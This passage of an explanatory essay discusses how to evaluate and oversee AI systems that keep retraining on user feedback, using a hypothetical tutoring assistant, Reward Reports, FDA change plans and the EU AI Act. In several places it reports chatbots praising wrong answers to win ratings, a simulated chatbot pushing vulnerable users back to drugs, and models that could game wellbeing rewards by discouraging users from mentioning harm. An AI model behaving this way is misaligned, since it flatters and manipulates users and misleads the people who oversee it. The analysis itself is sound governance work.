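The rule depends on what the evaluators want to claim. Freezing the model allows a clear claim about one version, but the company may have withdrawn that version by the time the results come out. If the company can keep changing the model, the result is about how it ran the assistant over those two years. A school may find this more useful, since it is accepting future updates as well as the present version. The tutoring trial includes both a fixed and a changing version for this reason. But if the fixed version has a memory, the way it treats each pupil will still change as it stores more facts about her, so the evaluators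 have to record those facts too.

For the changing version, the company could log every update and run the same set of test conversations after each one. If a score, such as the share of wrong answers that the assistant praises, changes by more than an agreed amount, some schools chosen at random would keep the previous version for another term. Evaluators could estimate the update's effect by comparing pupils at these schools with pupils at schools that received it. The company would apply urgent safety fixes everywhere at once, and evaluators would note the date. After a large change, the earlier findings still hold for the earlier system, but nobody should advertise them as findings about the new one.

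### Trials, records of real use and simulated users

No single method can do all of this. Mitchell and colleagues compare three that researchers already use to study people's long-term use of chatbots.

| Method | Strength | Weakness | Use in evaluating the tutoring assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Shows what caused a change | Usually lasts only weeks; people drop out, and may act differently because researchers are watching | Comparing schools with and without it |
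| Field study of real use | Covers ordinary behaviour by many kinds of people | Cannot separate the system's effect from other events; companies hold most of the data | Finding rare harms and the pupils they affect |
| Simulated users | Explores dangerous situations without exposing anyone | Becomes unrealistic over long periods; can repeat stereotypes and miss new risks | Choosing tests before any pupil takes part |

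Combining simulations, records of real use and trials makes sense because their weaknesses differ. Tests with simulated users showed that a chatbot trained on ratings could single out a vulnerable 2 percent of users, but not whether any real chatbot does. Records of real use could show whether similar conversations occur and what sort of people have them. Researchers could then recruit such people for a trial to find out whether the chatbot causes the harm or merely attracts people already in trouble.

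Simulation is weakest over the long periods that matter most here. Mitchell and colleagues point out that most simulators cover only a few conversations, and that it is hard to keep a simulated person consistent while her life changes in believable ways. A simulated pupil won't get flu or fall out with her best friend unless somebody programs it. Field studies involve real people's lives, but researchers seldom have the data. Some now ask users to donate their chat histories, though people who volunteer theirs may differ from those who don't.

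### What each result would allow someone to claim

| Result | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Good scores on conduct tests | This version behaves well in the situations tested | Its users come to no harm |
| More approval in an A/B test | People currently prefer this version | They are better off with it |
| No average difference with 380 people in each group | An average effect of 0.30 or more is unlikely over that period | Nobody was harmed |
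| The worst-off gain, and no susceptible group loses | The benefits reached these groups during the trial | The next version will do the same |
| Users and non-users both approve of the changes | The approval doesn't come only from the system's influence | The system was entitled to make the changes |

A developer with all five results could reasonably claim that its assistant treated the people in the trial fairly during that period, by the trial's standards. That is much more than most developers can claim now. The developer still couldn't claim that the assistant is just, because no trial can show whether the company is entitled to its power over pupils or what it will do with that power next year.

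The verdict also depends on the standard of justice the evaluators use. Suppose the assistant raises the average mark by six and the marks of the worst-off pupils by two, but makes the most susceptible pupils noticeably less happy. Someone who judges by total benefit may approve. A follower of Rawls would ask whether another design could have done more for the worst-off, and others would say that no gain in marks justifies harming the susceptible pupils. A trial can supply facts for this argument but can't settle it. Evaluators can at least publish their standard in advance, so that nobody chooses one afterwards to suit the results.

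### Problems that a larger trial would not solve

Researchers developed most psychological scales to study people's lives in general, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that the scales need further validation before anyone relies on them for conversations with chatbots. Many of the scales also reflect Western ideas of what a healthy person is like. A system may also change the standard people use when they answer, as Ibrahim and colleagues suspected their sycophantic chatbot had done. Asking about events, such as how often a pupil saw her friends last week, partly avoids this change in standards.

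Some researchers would estimate people's state of mind from their messages instead of using questionnaires. This would make frequent measurement much easier, but a pupil who never mentions being lonely may still be lonely. It would also mean analysing two years of private conversations, including remarks about classmates who never agreed to take part. Mitchell and colleagues recommend dynamic consent, which lets participants change their permissions during a study. In the DeepMind trial, people could have all their data deleted at the end. These rights are worth having even though they leave gaps in the results, perhaps in the data people most wanted to hide.

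Schools that lose the lottery may complain that the trial is withholding something useful. Evaluators could give every school the assistant eventually and choose the order at random. This is fairer than starting with the pupils who have the tidiest data, but once the last school joins, there are no schools without the assistant to compare against, so slow effects may go unmeasured. The assistant could also harm pupils, especially if evaluators have deliberately recruited susceptible ones. An independent group would need to review the results every few months and stop the trial if pupils were coming to serious harm.

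The hardest problem is that a measure stops being an independent check once developers train on it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest turning long-term measures of people's wellbeing into training rewards. These are surely better targets than thumbs-ups, and it would be odd to measure harm and do nothing about it. But if a company rewards its model when fewer users show signs of dependence in their messages, the model may learn either to make people less dependent or to steer them away from mentioning their dependence.

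*PersistBench* shows that a score can easily improve for the wrong reason. Pulipaka and colleagues tried giving models only those memories that closely resembled the question. The strictest filter reduced sycophancy failures from 88 to 14 percent, but it did so by removing nearly all the memories. They also tested 100 cases in which a good answer depended on remembering something about the user, and failures on those rose from 20 to 97 percent.

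One defence against this is to include cases of the opposite kind. Another is to keep some tests secret and replace them regularly, though a developer that sees its scores often enough can still learn what raises them. Outcomes in people's lives are harder to game than transcripts, as long as someone other than the developer collects them. For the tutoring assistant, the most trustworthy measure might be a paper exam that pupils sit without the assistant and that the company has never seen.

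## Who checks a system that keeps changing, and what can they require?

Suppose a school board approves the tutoring assistant in September, after a successful trial. By March the company has updated it 20 times using pupils' reactions, and no pupil still uses the version the board approved.

Small updates can add up to a change that nobody would have accepted. If each update lowers pupils' marks on unassisted work by 0.3, a test of any single update will probably miss the drop, but after 20 updates the loss is six marks. The board could demand a new trial before every update, but trials take months or years, and pupils would meanwhile be stuck with faults the company knew how to fix. Or it could approve the assistant once and trust the company from then on. Regulators and researchers have looked for something in between.

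### Agreeing on changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must authorise many medical devices before they go on sale, met this problem with devices that use AI. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets a manufacturer submit a plan for future changes along with its application. The plan describes the changes, how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA reviews and accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024), a law firm's summary of an earlier version, notes that this may be particularly useful for devices meant to evolve over time.

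A hypothetical program looks for strokes on brain scans, and its plan allows retraining every three months. Each new version must find at least 90 of the 100 strokes in a test set kept out of training, and its success rate in any age group must not be more than two percentage points below that of the version the FDA authorised. One update finds 93 strokes, but its success rate for patients under 50 falls from 88 to 84 percent, so the update fails and hospitals keep the old version. If the manufacturer wanted the program to look for tumours as well, it would have to apply again, because the plan doesn't mention tumours.

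The comparison with the authorised version is essential. If the plan compared each version only with the one before it, the program could lose two points every quarter, or eight points a year, and pass every time.

Frequent updates also weaken the protection of a test. If one update in 50 is harmful and the test catches nine out of ten of those, a company that updates four times a year will release a harmful version about once in 125 years. At the same rates, a company that updates every five hours, as Cursor does with its coding model, makes about 1,750 updates a year and will release three or four harmful ones. Smaller updates may be harmful less often, but their rate of harm would have to be about 440 times lower for both companies to release harmful versions equally often.

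Change plans suit the stroke program because doctors can usually establish whether a patient had a stroke, and the program doesn't influence the answer. They suit the tutoring assistant less well, because the company can test before release whether a new version praises wrong answers, but not whether pupils will still work alone after a term with it. A change plan for the assistant would therefore also need someone to keep watching what happens to pupils, with the power to reverse an update even if it passed every test.

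### A record of what a system optimises

Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, propose that the designers of a system that keeps changing write a Reward Report and revise it for as long as the system is in use. The report records why they chose an objective, what they expected to happen, and what evidence would prove them wrong. Developers already publish model cards, which describe how a trained model performs, but Gilbert and colleagues argue that even a new card for every version would not be enough, because it would leave out this information. An earlier policy paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), presents the reports as a tool for regulators as well as designers.

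A report has six parts: basic details, the purpose of the optimisation, the system's relationship with institutions and the people it affects, the engineering, the evaluations, and the plan for maintenance. The part on purpose separates performance metrics, which the designers reward or use for tuning, from oversight metrics, which they only watch. This keeps some measures independent of training. The designers have to explain why each oversight metric is not part of the reward.

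The maintenance part sets a date for the next review and lists triggers for an earlier one, such as a metric crossing a limit or a demand from a group with the right to call for an audit. It also contains a changelog, which records each update, the reason for it and what the designers learned. Gilbert and colleagues consider the changelog the main difference from other kinds of documentation.

They also want designers to look for three kinds of feedback. Control feedback is the system's response to what it has just observed, such as a chatbot's reply to the last message. Behaviour feedback changes the system itself, as when developers retrain it on users' ratings. Exogenous feedback is a change in the surrounding world, as when teachers stop setting essays because pupils have chatbots. Users' ratings wouldn't show that change, so a developer that studied only its own data would miss it.

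The paper's main example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and designed to improve from user feedback. Meta had already published model cards. Gilbert and colleagues worked with the designers on a Reward Report, which raised further questions, including how often Meta would retrain the model, which outputs would lead Meta to take the chatbot offline, and who could veto its operation. These are basic questions for anyone asked to approve a system that learns. The paper illustrates the method but does not test whether companies that write such reports treat their users any better.

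### A short Reward Report for the tutoring assistant

A shortened report for the assistant might look like this. All the details are invented.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Pupils can solve problems on their own by the end of the year |
| Rewarded in training | Correct answers after a hint (weight 0.7); thumbs-up ratings (0.3) |
| Watched but never rewarded | Marks in paper tests; minutes of use per evening; time spent on easier exercises; the gap between pupils with and without a quiet place to study |
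| Known failure | Praise for wrong answers raises ratings |
| Recourse | A teacher can correct a pupil's level, and must answer complaints within a week |
| Routine review | Every term, by the school board |
| Early review | Evening use rises by 20 percent; a pupil spends six weeks on easier exercises; the gap exceeds 20 marks; or 30 parents ask |

In the table, the goal is independent work, but training rewards correct answers after a hint. The assistant could therefore score well by giving hints that leave the pupil almost nothing to do. A board member could notice this problem and ask about it without knowing anything about machine learning.

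In September, pupils use the assistant for 30 minutes an evening and average 58 in a paper test. By November they use it for 39 minutes, a 30 percent increase that triggers a review. Their marks on the assistant's own exercises have risen from 62 to 65, but their average on the paper test is still 58. The company reads a sample of conversations and finds that the assistant now ends many explanations with a teasing puzzle. Pupils like the puzzles and stay to solve them, but learn little from them. The company reduces the weight on ratings from 0.3 to 0.1. By January, evening use is down to 31 minutes and the paper test average is 59. The company records the decision and the result in the changelog.

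The case of the girl who had flu in October would also trigger a review. Once she had been getting easier exercises for six weeks, a teacher would have to ask why, so the girl would lose six weeks of algebra instead of six months.

However, this works only if the company measures honestly and someone else can act on the results. A company that writes its own report can set limits it will never reach or describe a failure as a lesson learned. The board should set the limits, have teachers mark the paper tests, and require a contract that lets it go back to an earlier version. Without that right, the board could learn of a problem from the report but be unable to do anything about it.

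### What European law already bans

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, bans a few practices and sets requirements for uses it classes as high-risk. Two of the bans in Article 5 concern influence. They have applied since February 2, 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

The ban on harmful manipulation makes it illegal to sell, put into service or use an AI system that employs subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if two further conditions are met. The techniques must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, and they must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A second ban protects people who are especially easy to exploit, such as children, people with disabilities and people in precarious social or economic situations. The regulator's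 examples include a chatbot that promotes self-harm and a toy that encourages children to attempt dangerous challenges.

The words "or the effect" in the EU AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques matter for systems that learn to manipulate in training without anyone planning it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies even if nobody intended to manipulate. This avoids much of the difficulty of finding intent in a machine. A company might still argue that a technique that emerged from training is not "purposefully" manipulative. The European Commission's guidelines on the bans are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice would have to settle the question.

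Of the cases discussed so far, the simulated therapy chatbot that encouraged vulnerable users to go back to drugs fits the bans most easily. The cook who put his savings into a restaurant might have a case if he could show that the chatbot's praise was deceptive and changed his decision. The student whose video feed keeps him up at night would struggle to show significant harm, as would someone who had become slightly less satisfied with her friends after three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot. The bans target severe cases, and a small change in each of ten million people probably falls outside them.

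Article 5 also bans AI that infers emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. The tutoring assistant could not use a webcam to work out whether a pupil was bored. But the Bundesnetzagentur limits this ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so the assistant could probably still judge her mood from what she types.

### What the rules for high-risk systems will add

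High-risk uses under the AI Act include assessing what pupils have learned and scoring people's credit. The tutoring assistant and the bank's lending model would probably both qualify. A music recommender or a general chatbot usually would not, so the requirements below would do little for most people who use AI every day.

Article 15, as published on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, addresses feedback loops by requiring high-risk systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. This fits the case of a bank that rejects most applicants from one group and then has little evidence about how well the group's members repay. It fits less well if an assistant makes every pupil equally dependent on it, because the outputs might not be biased against anyone.

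Under Article 43 of the Act, a provider, meaning the company that develops a system or has it developed, must assess a high-risk system before release and again after any substantial modification. The European Commission's *Article 43* page gives an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes to these systems do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes this kind of learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out".

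An assistant that adjusts itself overnight is continuing to learn, but it is not obvious whether periodic retraining counts. If engineers collect ratings, train a new model and decide each Friday whether to release it, the company might call this continued learning, while a regulator might call it a series of modifications.

The exception resembles the FDA's change plans, but with much weaker outside review.

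| | FDA change plan | Reward Report | AI Act, Article 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the plan first | The FDA | Nobody, unless a customer or regulator insists | For most listed uses, the provider itself |
| What it covers | Specific changes and how to test them | The objective, observed effects and reviews | Changes determined at the first assessment |
| If a change goes beyond it | The manufacturer may need a new application | The designers revise the report | A substantial modification needs a new assessment |

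Providers carry out their own assessments of systems used in education and credit, among other uses. A company that wants to update its system would therefore also decide whether its earlier assessment covered the update. The Commission has the power to require outside assessment for these uses later.

Article 72 requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after release, following a written plan. Something like a Reward Report could enter European law through these plans. The Commission must publish guidance on them, with a template, by September 2, 2027. If the template covered only accuracy and breakdowns, a provider could follow it and never find out that pupils had stopped working alone. The template could also require providers to state what the training rewards, which effects on users they monitor, and what result would make them withdraw an update.

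None of these requirements protects a pupil yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted by the European Parliament and Council of the EU in July, postponed the main high-risk requirements to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as education and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The lawmakers postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

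Systems already on the market have even longer to comply. The requirements will apply to them only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date, so a private school that buys the assistant in November 2027 might use it for years without this protection. The company could argue that retraining changes the model's parameters but not its design, even if the assistant has come to treat pupils quite differently. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case, but a state school's assistant might not have to comply before then, when a pupil who is 12 now will be 15 or 16.

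### What inspectors can demand

The Digital Omnibus also makes the AI Office, part of the European Commission, solely responsible for supervising most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT. The office also supervises AI that is part of the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities would usually supervise a small company's tutoring assistant built on another company's model.

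On paper, the AI Office has considerable powers. It can enter business premises, question staff, order a company to give access to its system and explain it, and appoint independent auditors. It can fine companies and add daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily income or turnover until they cooperate. It can also act on complaints, even before it opens a formal investigation.

The AI Office's procedures are slower than the systems it oversees. When a national authority asks it to look into a suspected violation, the office has up to four months to say whether it will act. A company that retrains every five hours would release nearly 600 versions in that time. The office can order a company to keep data and documents, but the order cannot bring back a version the company has already deleted.

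A general duty to keep every released version would solve this at a modest cost. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. A year of versions at five-hour intervals would need about 245 terabytes, which a company that can train such models can easily afford. Investigators could then put the same questions to the March and September versions and compare the answers. They would also need the instructions and memories that each version used, and storing those raises more serious privacy problems than storing the models does.

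The largest platforms and search engines must also comply with the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022, which requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to users' mental wellbeing and to public debate. They must offer a version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling, and give approved researchers access to data for studying those risks. This law addresses gradual influence better than the AI Act's bans do, because a risk can be systemic even if no single user could prove significant harm.

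A feed without profiling helps someone who doesn't want a platform to infer her interests from her behaviour. But it may not undo earlier influence, as with the accounts that people in the X experiment kept following. To identify what caused a change, researchers need a record of what the system showed people and when the operator retrained it, as well as what people clicked.

### What users can do for themselves

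Users can exercise some controls without a regulator, such as deleting an assistant's memories or refusing a personalised feed. These controls work best against errors that a user can see. A user can quickly correct an assistant that has wrongly recorded her as a vegetarian, but she can't correct a tendency to flatter her that came from millions of other people's ratings.

Appeals suit decisions that affect one person, such as a refused loan or a pupil's level in algebra. An appeal needs a reviewer who can change the result and will look for other people with the same problem. If a teacher corrects the level an assistant set for a girl who had flu, the assistant may still make the same mistake with the next pupil who falls ill. A log of successful appeals would give the company a reason to change how the assistant classifies pupils after an absence.

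Users' threat to leave is stronger if they can take their data with them. In many circumstances, EU data protection law gives people the right to move data they have provided to one service to another. A user of an AI tutor could take her conversations and saved instructions to a rival, but not what the old company's model has learned from them. She would also have to check what she was taking, because a note that she is weak at algebra may lead the new tutor to start her on the same easy exercises.

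These controls let people respond to a system whose objective somebody else has chosen. Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue in *Hard choices in artificial intelligence* that the people a system affects should also have channels for shaping the criteria behind its design. They distinguish uncertainty about a standard from the absence of one. A tutoring assistant may be uncertain which answers the syllabus accepts, and can learn this from examples. But the school may never have decided how long a pupil should struggle before getting help. The assistant can't then find the answer in the ratings, and people have to work one out together.

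Dobbe and colleagues borrow the idea of a hard choice from the philosopher Ruth Chang. In a hard choice, the options are valuable in different ways and neither is better overall, but the choice may still matter a great deal. Suppose pupils who use one version of the assistant score 66 with its help and 58 without it, while pupils who use another version score 63 and 62. A panel of parents, teachers and pupils could choose between the versions each year and record its reasons in the Reward Report.

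Such a panel would also have weaknesses. Parents who work evenings may not come, and the company could influence the vote by choosing which two versions to offer. Paying people to attend might bring in more parents, and including families from schools that don't use the assistant would add people whose standards it has not shaped.

### Who should do the work?

Controls can move work from companies to users. Suppose a person uses ten services with five relevant settings each, and checks every setting once every three months in case an update has changed it. At three minutes per check, her 200 checks a year would take ten hours, assuming she understands every setting. People with little time or technical confidence will do fewer checks, so protection that depends on settings may be weakest for the people who most need it.

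A harder problem is that people must notice a harm before they can use a control against it. Most of the Claude users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs, for instance, had no reason to delete anything or complain. A company could therefore offer excellent controls and cite their low use as proof that its users are content.

There is a serious case against letting officials decide how chatbots may influence people. Many people prefer a sycophantic chatbot when they can choose, and one man credits GPT-4o with talking him out of suicide. An official who decides that attachments to chatbots are unhealthy is overruling adults about their own lives, and may understand those lives less well than they do. Officials also have their own interests, and a government that can tell a company which kinds of persuasion are acceptable may come to regard criticism of the government as manipulation.

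This objection is strong against rules about what an assistant may say to a willing adult. It is much weaker against rules that make a company disclose what it rewards the model for, keep old versions and allow independent tests, because these rules don't take choices away from users. The company already chooses for users whenever it retrains the model. Pupils are a different case because the school has decided that they will use the assistant, and adults routinely limit what companies may do to children.

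It seems reasonable to let adults control their chatbot's memory, tone and personalisation, and to have outsiders check what no single user can see, such as the reward it is trained on, the effects of updates and the differences between groups of users. A user who wants a flattering chatbot could have one, but the company would still have to show an inspector that it had not made everyone else's more flattering.

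Political interference remains a danger, and publicity offers some protection against it. The European Parliament and Council of the EU require the AI Office to publish its decisions on violations and binding commitments, including the company's name and any penalty, and companies can challenge fines in court. If an official orders a company to change its chatbot, users would need to know about the order too, because they may be unable to tell an improvement the regulator demanded from one the company wanted.
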